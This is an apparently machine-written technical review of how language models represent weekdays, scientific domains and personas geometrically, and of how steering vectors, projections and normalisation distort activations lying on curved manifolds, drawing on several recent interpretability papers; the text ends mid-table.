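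The result also complicates the idea of an off-distribution point. An activation between the average positions of Monday and Tuesday can be ordinary, because some texts put Monday there. But ordinary text rarely produces an activation between the positions that the same text would give Monday and Tuesday. Adding the difference between two centroids preserves the text's shift, whereas setting the activation to a fixed point on the average ring erases it. The common shift also fits the idea that features add together, but it doesn't show whether the shifts from different texts, and so the broader context, lie on a curve of their own.

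### Colours, ages and numbers

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are an unfavourable case for continuity. There are only seven, each has its own token, and no word refers to a day between Monday and Tuesday. Training a model to predict text therefore does little to give the arc between two days a meaning. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, to future work.

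Colour would be a better test because text mentions colours between the main ones, such as turquoise. If the curve is continuous, turquoise should lie between blue and green, and sensitivity should be fairly even along the curve. If the model instead sorted colours into a few named categories, turquoise would lie near one of them, and edits along the curve would produce steps as they do for weekdays.

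Ages and numbers also differ from weekdays in that their known values are packed closely together. The clouds for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, overlap and leave hardly any gap to test. Neighbouring ages would probably also lead to similar continuations. By analogy with "mist" and "dust", the output might change gradually from 34 to 35, and perhaps more abruptly from 17 to 18, where the legal consequences change. No one has yet run the weekday tests on ages.

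An ordered quantity doesn't necessarily produce a simple curve, either. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compares bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and numeric magnitude in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. One-dimensional curves appeared when the token alone determined the value. When the model had to combine information from several positions or infer the value from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Whether a model represents age continuously could therefore depend on whether the age is written as a number or has to be inferred from a description.

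## Whether domain, task and persona context is flat or curved

The text c before a weekday mostly shifts the whole ring of weekday activations by a vector t(c), without rotating it. The shifts for different texts could fill one flat subspace, fall into a separate flat subspace for each domain, or lie on a curved manifold. Studies of scientific topics, of named entities and of personas each favour a different answer, partly because they measured different things.

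### Three hypotheses and their predictions

Suppose that k numbers, in a list z, describe everything about a context that the model represents. The three possibilities are then

one flat subspace: t(c) = m + Uz

several flat subspaces: t(c) = m_D + U_D z, where D is the domain

curved manifold: t(c) = φ(z)

The matrix U is the same for every context, while U_D and the centre m_D vary with the domain. The function φ is smooth but curved, like the function for a circle.

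| | One flat subspace | Several flat subspaces | Curved manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and intrinsic dimension over all contexts | About equal | Linear is larger | Linear is larger |
| Linear and intrinsic dimension within one domain | About equal | About equal | Linear is larger if the domain covers enough of the manifold |
| Geodesic and straight-line distance | Equal | Equal within a domain, but there may be no path between domains | Geodesic is longer, by a growing margin as contexts get further apart |
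| A direction found in one domain and used in another | Works | Works badly | Works less well the further away the other domain is |

A gap between linear and intrinsic dimension is evidence against a single flat subspace, but it doesn't show whether the contexts form several flat patches or one curved manifold. Ten domains that each fill a 20-dimensional subspace have an intrinsic dimension of 20 and can have a linear dimension of 209 (ten times 20, plus nine for the positions of the ten centres). A curved 20-dimensional manifold could give the same two numbers. The difference would show up only within a domain or in contexts between domains. A study that samples a few well-separated domains will find several flat patches either way, because a small enough piece of a curved manifold is nearly flat.

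The last row of the table depends on later layers as well as on geometry. Because those layers are nonlinear, the same change to the activations can have different effects in two contexts, even if both lie in one flat subspace.

### Scientific topics

The broadest evidence for the flat view comes from Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*. They took about 15,000 to 20,000 scientific abstracts from each of six fields (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics) and ran them through 11 open models, from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They recorded the activation at each abstract's last token in every layer. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they looked for a hyperplane, or flat boundary, that completely separated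 one field's abstracts from the other's.

| Model | Best layer | Pairs perfectly separated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 12 | 0 of 15 | 96.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 47 | 8 of 15 | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40 | 14 of 15 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 38 to 40 | 15 of 15 | 100% |

Separation generally improved towards the last layers, though it rose and fell between neighbouring layers in the Mistral and Gemma models. Computer science and electrical engineering were the hardest pair to separate, and the boundary between them failed as soon as the researchers hid the rarest words. For the other pairs, accuracy stayed high until they had hidden words up to the 50% or 60% point on their word-frequency scale, so the separation between fields doesn't depend only on technical terms.

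Saglam and colleagues used the same method to separate tasks. They gave models identical questions with and without a 15-token instruction to think step by step, and a hyperplane separated the two sets of activations even more reliably than it had separated the fields. From reading the outputs, they judged that adding the difference between the two averages at the last token made models reason step by step without the instruction, more often in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral than in Llama 3.1 8B.

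They also counted the PCA directions needed to explain 90% of the variance within a field. The count was often less than 10% of the activation's dimensions, or fewer than about 410 in a model with 4,096. They call this count the intrinsic dimension, but it is the linear dimension. A fairly small flat subspace therefore holds most of the variation among, say, physics abstracts. They infer that the representations are approximately linear, which would follow only if the abstracts filled that subspace. A 20-dimensional curved manifold could also fit into 400 flat dimensions. Their description of the calculation doesn't mention subtracting the mean. If they didn't subtract it, the mean would count as variance along one direction and reduce the number of directions needed.

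### Why separability does not prove flatness

A hyperplane can separate two curved sets of points as easily as two flat ones, because the test depends only on which side each point falls. Separation is also easier in more dimensions. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can typically separate up to about 2d randomly labeled points. Saglam and colleagues left out economics and finance because those fields had fewer abstracts than some models have dimensions. The pairs they kept had more than 31,000 abstracts each, far above the limit of about 8,200 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the separation there. But larger models have activations with more dimensions, which alone may explain some of their advantage in the table.

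A linear probe that predicts a continuous quantity has the same weakness. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, turned each pair into 256 random waves, and fed the waves to a small network. A linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions can approximate nearly any smooth function, so the probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing.

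With 1,024 units, the untrained network bent the square into a saddle, while a network trained with weight decay laid it out as a flat plane. The probe did equally well on both. What distinguished them was a regression in the opposite direction, from the numbers z to the activations f:

R²_rev = 1 − (average of ‖f − Wz − μ‖²) / (average of ‖f − f̄‖²)

Here W and μ are the best-fitting matrix and offset, and f̄ is the mean activation. The score is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of z explains. It was 0.99 for the flat plane and about 0.2 for the saddle. A third network, trained without weight decay, scored 0.78.

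A low R²_rev rules out a flat code that dominates the activation, but it doesn't prove that the code is curved. For the bent line from the temperature example, φ(z) = zv₁ + z²v₂ with z spread evenly between −1 and 1, the variance is 1/3 along v₁ and 4/45 along v₂. Because z² is uncorrelated with z, R²_rev is 15/19, or about 0.79. It would be the same if the coordinate along v₂ had the same variance but were unrelated to z. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore suggest adding measures that can detect a curve, such as intrinsic dimension. They also propose checking whether the leading PCA directions are linear functions of z and whether a probe still works under changed conditions.

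Their tests on trained models used images. In one image model, a probe recovered the positions of objects with an R² of 0.88, yet those positions accounted for only 18% of the variance. They propose the same checks for language models but have not run them. The checks would reveal little about the shape of the six scientific fields, because the labels provide only six averages, and any six points lie in a flat five-dimensional space. To find a bend, researchers would have to measure something that varies within or between fields.

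### Separate subspaces for different kinds of entity

Separability also doesn't establish whether different domains share a subspace. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do for facts such as "Osaka is part of Japan" and "Japan is part of Eastern Asia". Their five domains are kinds of entity (locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms), so the study concerns the context in which a model handles a fact more than the genre of a whole document.

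For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they approximated the model's own computation with a linear formula:

parent ≈ W · child + b

W is the average Jacobian, or matrix of rates of change, of the parent's activation with respect to the child's. The researchers ran the formula backwards to turn the activation for "Japan" into a direction that places in Japan should share. To read a fact, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest product with the child's activation. To change a fact, they subtracted the direction for France from the activation for "Paris" at every layer and added the direction for Germany. The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on held-out branches of each hierarchy, such as Asia and Africa for locations.

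| Domain | Parent read correctly | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| Persons | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

The scores were best when the researchers limited W to between 150 and 250 dimensions. They then applied the formula from one domain to the entities of another. Reading accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but the edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs almost never.

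This difference can arise without curvature. Suppose the borrowed direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction that later layers use. Reading can still work with this weak signal, because the correct parent only has to score higher than the others. But an edit of normal length moves the activation only a fifth as far as intended along the useful direction, and nearly all of its length goes into directions that may do nothing or cause damage.

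Sakata and colleagues also measured how much the subspaces of two domains overlap. If the columns of V_A and V_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span two r-dimensional subspaces, the overlap is

‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖² / r

where the squared length is the sum of all the squared entries. It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages r/d for random ones, about 0.05 for 200 dimensions out of 4,096. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them. The arrangement inside each subspace was nevertheless similar. A method that compares the clusters and loops in two sets of points gave an average distance of 1.88 between domains, against 4.87 between a domain and nouns from ordinary text.

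These results are evidence against a single flat subspace for hierarchical facts, at least for the part of the representation that affects the output. They fit several flat subspaces well. But there are no intermediate cases between the five domains, so five distant regions of one curved manifold would give much the same result. The researchers also didn't test whether each domain is flat inside. Many edits failed even within a domain, and in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, only 12% of edits within the organisms domain succeeded. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 14B may not linearly encode whatever determines its answers.

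### Distances between personas

The most direct claim that context is curved concerns personas, the characters that a prompt tells a model to play. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters. The rest were short descriptions, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B answer 40 questions about everyday situations as each persona. For each answer, they took the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona. They averaged the 40 differences to get one point per persona, in layer 16 for Llama and Qwen and layer 14 for Mistral.

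Two methods put the intrinsic dimension between 15 and 23, depending on the model and layer. One compares distances to successive neighbours, and the other counts the directions in each neighbourhood that vary more than random noise would. The linear dimension, which is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance, was between 200 and 500. This gap is not clear evidence against a single flat subspace, because the linear dimension includes directions that contain only noise, which the second method is designed to exclude.

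The main test was whether distance between activations predicts difference in behaviour. The personas answered a separate set of 150 questions, and Xu and colleagues scored how much their choices and wording differed. They then built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one that behaved similarly to it and one that behaved very differently. A distance measure is correct on a triplet if it places the similar persona closer to the anchor, so random guessing would score 50%.

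| Distance between activations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, with directions rescaled | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Isomap, which follows paths through neighbours | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Geodesic, with paths and local rescaling | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Rescaling makes a step count for more if it goes in a direction in which personas rarely differ. To calculate the geodesic distance, the researchers linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and gave a step δ between two of them the length

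√( Σ (vₐᵀδ)² / (λₐ + ε) )

where the vₐ are the main directions of variation in that neighbourhood, λₐ is the variance along each, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The distance between any two personas is the length of the shortest chain of such steps.

The ranking was the same in all three models, and geodesic distance also did best when the researchers used only multiple-choice answers, which don't depend on any measure of similarity between texts. But the triplets were meant to be easy, with the similar persona drawn from the nearest 5% and the different one from the farthest 20%, and people agreed with the labels in 86% of the cases they checked. Geodesic distance was still wrong on almost a third of them, so the geometry of these averaged activations captures only part of how personas behave.

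### How much of the gain comes from curvature

Rescaling alone raised accuracy in Llama by 2.2 points, and it does not require curvature, because a flat sheet stretched by a different factor in each direction stays flat. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to curvature and its interaction with rescaling, but one of their own comparisons suggests a smaller role for curvature. When they kept the paths but measured each step by its ordinary length, accuracy in Llama was 63.8%, only 1.7 points above straight-line distance. Isomap also uses ordinary lengths and gained 3.7 points, but it adds a step that places the points in a flat space so that the distances between them match the path lengths. Following paths without rescaling therefore accounted for between 1.7 and 3.7 of the 6.1 points.

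If personas form separate groups, a path through neighbouring points can show whether two personas belong to the same group better than a straight line does, even if every group is flat. Rescaling distances by the local variance can also make the shortest path curve through a flat space. If people on a level field crowd together at one end and spread out at the other, the shortest route across the field, measured in units of the local spread, would be a curve.

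Similar problems affect the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance, which Xu and colleagues use to measure how curved the region between two personas is. The ratio exceeded 1.2 for about 60% of random pairs. They treat a ratio of 1 as flat, but a path through neighbouring points zigzags even in flat data. On a square grid with links only to the four adjacent points, the path between opposite corners is 1.41 times the straight-line distance. Their formula also measures each step in standard deviations, so as written the two distances have different units. Computing the ratio for a flat cloud of 2,000 random points with the same variances would be a good control, because it would show what ratio to expect without curvature.

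Xu and colleagues instead checked their method on two curved surfaces with known geodesics, a sphere and a rolled-up sheet. Their estimates had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 with the true distances. Those surfaces are two-dimensional and had 5,000 points each, whereas the 2,000 personas lie in about 20 dimensions. This makes them extremely sparse, equivalent to a grid with fewer than 1.5 values per dimension, so the neighbourhoods are large. In Llama, each contained about 110 personas, more than 5% of the total. Xu and colleagues accept that their estimates are probably less accurate for personas than for the test surfaces.

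They also report positive curvature among professional personas and negative curvature among fictional ones, and found that differences in density didn't explain this. Their measure, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, compares the neighbourhoods of two linked points. It is positive if the neighbourhoods are closer together than the points, and negative if they are further apart. Even in a flat space, it tends to be positive within tight groups and negative on the links between them. Ollivier–Ricci curvature therefore differs from the curvature that matters for steering, which is how sharply the manifold bends within activation space.

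In Llama, geodesic distance was 11.7 points more accurate than straight-line distance in the quarter of cases with the highest ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance, and 1.4 points more accurate in the quarter with the lowest. Some of this pattern is automatic, since two measures that nearly agree can't differ much in accuracy. But the result is still informative, because geodesic distance was usually right where the two disagreed.

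### Steering between personas

Xu and colleagues then compared two ways of steering models from one persona to another. The linear method adds a weighted average of the two persona vectors, (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂, with t between 0 and 1. The geodesic method finds the shortest chain of personas from x₁ to x₂, smooths it into a curve, and adds the vector for a point on that curve. This vector is rescaled so that its length changes evenly from that of x₁ to that of x₂. The table shows results in Llama for 50 pairs whose geodesic distance is high relative to their straight-line distance, averaged over ten points along each path.

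| Measure | Straight line | Rotation from x₁ to x₂ | Chain of personas, unsmoothed | Smoothed geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity among answers at the same point | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Share of steps that move a personality trait the right way | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Closeness to observed personas | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The straight line fell furthest behind the geodesic at the midpoint. Similarity among answers was 0.72 at both ends of either path, but at the midpoint it fell to 0.43 on the straight line and 0.66 on the geodesic. In one example, the researchers steered from a paediatrician who avoids conflict to a combative trial lawyer, and asked how the persona would respond to public criticism at work. Halfway along the straight line, the answer both welcomed and rejected the criticism, while the answer halfway along the geodesic calmly accepted the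 valid points and asked for a follow-up meeting. For pairs with a low ratio, the two methods were nearly equal, with similarities of 0.68 and 0.70.

A model can also raise the similarity among its answers by repeating itself, so the human ratings matter. Three people rated 100 dialogues from 1 to 5 for how natural the persona seemed. Geodesic steering averaged 3.82 and linear steering 3.41, and the difference was largest for pairs with a high ratio (3.91 against 3.18). Closeness to observed personas is much weaker evidence, because the researchers measured it on the same network of neighbours they had used to build the path.

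Vector length probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Averaging two equally long vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector, so linear steering may be weaker at the midpoint. But rotating one vector into the other avoids this shortening and scored only slightly better than the straight line.

A simpler explanation is that the geodesic passes through real personas. Between the paediatrician and the lawyer, the chain probably includes a tactful professional whose vector came from a coherent character. This explanation would hold even if personas formed separate flat groups with nothing between them. The smoothed path is some evidence against such gaps, because it includes points between the observed personas and still did better than the unsmoothed chain in Llama and Qwen. In Mistral, both had a similarity score of 0.66.

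The experiment supports the claim that moving in a straight line between the vectors of distant personas produces less coherent characters than following a path through known personas. It doesn't establish whether those personas lie on a continuous curved manifold or in several groups.

### Straighter paths in longer contexts

The geometry of context may also change as a model reads. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, followed the activations of successive tokens in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model. They call the step from one token's activation to the next v, and measure the turning angle between two steps:

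cₖ = arccos( vₖ₊₁ᵀvₖ / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) )

An angle of zero means the activations continue in a straight line. In ordinary text, the path became straighter in the middle layers. It straightened less when the researchers shuffled the words.

They then placed 36 words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model random walks between adjacent words, from which it had to work out the grid. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model assigned higher scores to adjacent words, and the path over a short new walk became straighter and lower-dimensional. In a related task, withheld pairs of words also produced straighter paths, so the model was doing more than copying.

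Tasks taught by example gave a different result. When the examples paired countries with their capitals, the path through the repeated formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path through the answer didn't. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that no single geometric change explains learning from context.

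This curvature measures how the path of activations turns from token to token within one text, whereas the three hypotheses concern the shape of a set of contexts. A path's curvature does not show whether the surface it lies on is curved, since a path can zigzag across a flat plane or run straight along the side of a cylinder. Three unrelated activations in a high-dimensional space have a turning angle of about 120 degrees, so a path can become straighter and still be far from a line. The result does affect how researchers should measure context, because a subspace or manifold fitted to short prompts may not describe the same task after a thousand tokens. The study included no interventions, so it is unknown whether straighter paths help the model predict or only accompany better predictions.

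### Local flatness and global shape

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* estimates the intrinsic dimension of activations on ordinary text in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The estimates are only 1% to 3% of the number of coordinates in an activation, which would be about 8 to 23 dimensions in the smallest GPT-2. The paper also reports curvature consistent with a smooth manifold. These measurements cover all contexts at once, so the manifold would combine the effects of words, grammar and context, and its curvature can't be attributed to context alone.

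Even very low local curvature would be compatible with a strongly curved overall shape. On a circle of radius 100, a step of length 1 along the tangent leaves the circle by only 0.005. Yet opposite points are still 57% further apart along the circle than in a straight line, as on a circle of any size. For small steps, the deviation from the tangent is approximately

κs² / 2

where κ is the curvature and s is the length of the step. A curvature is therefore small or large only in comparison with the distances a researcher cares about. Multiplying all activations by ten would divide every curvature by ten without changing the shape. For control, what matters is how long a steering vector is compared with the radius 1/κ.

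### A test for curvature between domains

None of the studies reviewed here tests whether domain context is curved. Saglam and colleagues measured separability and linear dimension, and Sakata and colleagues compared flat subspaces. The experiments that remove language information don't test for curvature either, because they assume a flat subspace from the start. A direct test needs texts that lie between domains as well as texts from each one. Abstracts listed under more than one field, such as physics and biology, could serve as the texts in between, but Saglam and colleagues discarded them.

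The test should first isolate the context from the effects of each abstract's final words. Ending every abstract with the same few neutral sentences and averaging the activations at those sentences' last tokens would remove most of these effects. Repeating this with a different set of sentences would give a second estimate for each abstract, and the difference between the two estimates would measure the noise.

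PCA on small neighbourhoods would then show how the local subspace changes between physics and biology. The overlap between neighbourhoods should stay constant if there is one flat subspace, drop suddenly at the boundary if each field has its own flat subspace, and decline gradually if the manifold is curved. Small samples reduce the overlap even when the true subspace is the same, so the researcher should compare every value with the overlap between two halves of a single neighbourhood.

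A second measurement would use the midpoint between two activations. On a gently curved manifold, the midpoint lies about κs²/8 from the manifold, where κ is the curvature and s is the distance between the activations, so the gap should grow with the square of that distance. In a flat region that the contexts fill, the midpoint should be about as close to real contexts as they are to each other. The researcher would need to repeat the calculation on flat random data with the same variances and number of points, a control that the persona study lacks. The researcher should also plot mixed abstracts individually, because an average could hide two separate groups, as it could for sentences that were ambiguous between two weekdays.

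Finally, an intervention could test whether the shape affects the model's output. For example, a researcher could find a direction that makes continuations of physics abstracts more technical, then add it at a fixed length to the activations for abstracts further and further from physics. They would also find the best direction separately at each distance, in case some abstracts are harder to steer. If the physics direction gradually lost its effect while the local directions kept theirs, this would be good evidence that the relevant part of the context is curved. If the physics direction stopped working abruptly at the boundary between fields, a separate steering vector for each domain would probably be enough.

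## What projecting or adding a vector does to a point on a curve

On an idealised weekday circle, it is easy to calculate where linear steering and projection put an activation. Projecting onto the plane that contains the circle doesn't distort it. Linear edits go wrong when they keep too few dimensions, move through the plane without following the curve, or discard everything outside the plane. How much this harms the output depends on how later layers treat unusual activations, and the theory about that is less certain. Even an activation that no prompt could produce can leave the output unharmed.

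### Straight steps from a circle

Take seven days equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, as in Engels and colleagues' circular probe, with Monday at (1, 0) and the centre at (0, 0). Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Steering from Monday towards the day k days later adds a times the difference between the two. The activation moves along a straight line, and its distance r from the centre is given by

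r² = 1 − a(1 − a)c²

where c = 2 sin(πk/7) is the straight-line distance between the two days. The activation is on the circle at a = 0 and a = 1, and inside it for values in between. At the midpoint, r equals cos(πk/7).

| Days apart | Straight-line distance | Radius at the midpoint | Gap between midpoint and circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

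Whether these gaps matter depends on how widely natural activations scatter. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for one day typically lay 0.23 ring radii from their average, after they subtracted the shift due to the surrounding text. The gap of 0.10 between neighbouring days is well within that scatter, so the straight line and the arc between them are practically the same path, but a gap of 0.78 is far outside it.

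Researchers often scale steering vectors beyond their natural length, and the formula covers this too. Adding twice the difference between Monday and Tuesday to Monday gives a point 1.58 from the centre, in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. Larger values of a mostly push the activation outwards, and the nearest day is never later than Wednesday.

The same vector also has different effects on different days. It moves Monday exactly to Tuesday, but it moves Friday most of a day back, to a point 1.32 from the centre whose nearest day is Thursday.

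A steering vector estimated from small differences points roughly along the tangent, the line that touches the circle at the starting point. A step of length s along the tangent from Monday ends at (1, s), which has radius √(1 + s²). For small s, this radius is about 1 + s²/2, so the point is about s²/2 outside the circle, which matches the earlier formula κs²/2 with κ = 1.

| Step s | Distance outside the circle | Angle covered |
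|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 6° |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.41 | 45° |
| 2 | 1.24 | 63° |

A tangent step always turns the activation by less than 90 degrees. The step would have to be more than four radii long to bring the activation closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar effect in model outputs, where straight paths pass through outputs far from the natural ones.

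### Projecting the circle

The table shows what two projections do to each day. The first keeps only the axis through Monday and the centre, and the second removes that axis and keeps the other.

| Day | Keeping only Monday's axis | Removing Monday's axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0) | (0, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0) | (0, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0) | (0, 0.43) |
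| Friday | (−0.90, 0) | (0, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, 0) | (0, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, 0) | (0, −0.78) |

Projecting the seven days onto one axis leaves only four distinct values. Monday has its own value, but Tuesday now coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. No later layer can use the remaining coordinate to tell the two days in each pair apart.

Removing the axis moves Monday to the centre of the circle. The other days keep distinct values, but they no longer lie on the circle. If the model's answer depends on which day is nearest in angle, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday would all count as Wednesday, and Friday, Saturday and Sunday as Saturday. Monday would be equally close to all seven original positions. An edit meant to delete only "Monday" would therefore also corrupt other days.

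Removing the whole plane moves every day to the centre of the circle. This is right if the aim is to erase the day, but the centre is one radius away from each day's original point. If the formula's centre m is the average over general text instead of the average over weekdays, the activation gets that text's average coordinates in the plane, which may be more ordinary.

Projecting onto the plane that contains a circle leaves every point on the circle where it was, because the projection changes only coordinates outside the plane. The same holds for any curve and any flat subspace that contains it, so linear projection does not necessarily flatten a curved feature. If the curve also ripples out of the plane, the projection removes the ripples, and preserving them requires a subspace with more dimensions.

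### Three sources of harm

A curve's linear dimension is larger than its intrinsic dimension, so keeping or removing too few dimensions does harm. For example, a researcher who knows that the day of the week is a single variable might look for a single direction and miss the second dimension of the plane that contains the circle of days.

Moving a point within the right subspace can also do harm if the move ignores the curve. Steering can do this, and so can patching one coordinate at a time, which treats the coordinates as independent. For example, combining Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's second gives (1, 0.97), which is 1.40 from the centre and doesn't correspond to any day.

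An intervention can move an activation off-distribution even when the manifold is flat, provided it has edges, so an off-distribution result is not evidence of curvature. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider natural activations that fill a flat disc of radius r centred at the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind eventually produces points outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

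The last source of harm is discarding everything outside the plane, and it can be by far the largest. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and an activation's other features put it 10 units from the centre in directions perpendicular to the plane. Removing the activation's component in the plane moves it by 1 unit, while keeping only that component moves it by 10. Keeping only that component leaves the activation exactly on the circle, but loses the information about the topic, the grammar and the rest of the sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clock time at the weekday's token would also be lost, because it lies almost entirely outside the ring's plane.

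Setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average is sometimes harmless. Engels and colleagues did this when they moved the starting day around the circle, and the models still gave the new answer. But their prompts all asked the same kind of question, so the average preserved the question, which an average over varied text would not do.

### Why later layers can mishandle unusual activations

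Training adjusts the later layers only on the activations that text produces. Their response to other activations is whatever the same weights happen to give. Grant and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a small example, in which three units read a four-number activation h:

unit 1 = ReLU( 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5 )

unit 2 = ReLU( h₂ − 0.5 )

unit 3 = ReLU( h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ )

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The steering vector v is the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

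| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both B activations to class A. The second changes through unit 1, which natural A activations also use, but the first changes only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Unit 3 happens to help here. In a real model, though, a unit that is active only off-distribution could just as well push the output towards something irrelevant.

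The average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is 0, so it does not count as class A, much as the centre of the weekday circle is not a day. A difference-in-means vector points from one class's average to the other's.

Normalisation is a more general reason for strong edits to fail. Before each attention and MLP step, and again before the output, a transformer rescales its input to a roughly standard length. In one common version, apart from some learned weights,

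N(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Suppose v is perpendicular to h and equally long. After the edit h + av and normalisation, the component along h has 1/√(1 + a²) of the vector's total length. This fraction is 0.71 for a = 1, 0.32 for a = 3 and 0.10 for a = 10. All the information stored in h therefore reaches the next layer weakened, including information unrelated to the steered concept.

Such steering strengths are realistic. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer.

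Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that when a researcher adds av at every token position and a becomes very large, the model's output scores approach those for N(v) alone, which don't depend on the prompt. Later layers can't prevent this because normalisation limits the size of their contributions while av keeps growing. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness" and "laughter", regardless of the text. The prompt would lose its influence even if every natural activation lay in a flat subspace.

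### The validity-decay model

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to explain the effects of steering at all strengths by distance from a manifold. They separate these effects into preference, which is the model's leaning towards the target concept, and utility, which is its ability to answer the question coherently, whichever way it leans.

They measure both with pairs of answers, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. For a restaurant review, the pair might be one answer that praises the food and one that criticises it. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, then

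preference = log( P₊ / P₋ )

utility = log( (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) )

The model rests on two main assumptions. First, for inputs that the language model handles well, activations almost always lie close to some low-dimensional set. Second, an activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which measures how reliably the later layers can use it and which never rises with distance from that set. Average validity D falls as steering gets stronger, and this fall causes most of the loss of ability. Xu and colleagues choose a convenient formula for it:

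D(a) = ( 1 + (a − a₀)² / L )^(−p)

Here a₀ is the strength at which the straight steering path meets the manifold again, L sets how far the activation can go before validity drops, and p sets how fast it then drops. Positive and negative strengths have separate constants. Preference and utility follow as

preference = (ka + c) D(a) + b

utility = c′ D(a) + b′

where k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept. Utility has no term in a outside D(a), because the researchers assume that the steering vector has almost no component along the direction for utility. Each equation also has its own constants inside D.

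With a₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. If k = 1 and the other constants in the preference equation are zero, preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at those strengths. Preference falls between strengths 2 and 4 because the later layers make less use of the vector's push towards the concept, even though the push is stronger.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three datasets, which covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten assorted concepts from the AxBench benchmark. They also tried changing the models' weights instead of adding a vector. Preference typically rose in a straight line for weak interventions, then bent and levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength. The table shows R² for steering with a difference in means, first averaged over the three datasets used for fitting,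 then for the same curves on new questions. A negative value means the curve predicts worse than always predicting the average.

| Curve | Fitted data | New: psychopathy | New: power-seeking | New: AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, preference | 0.98 | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
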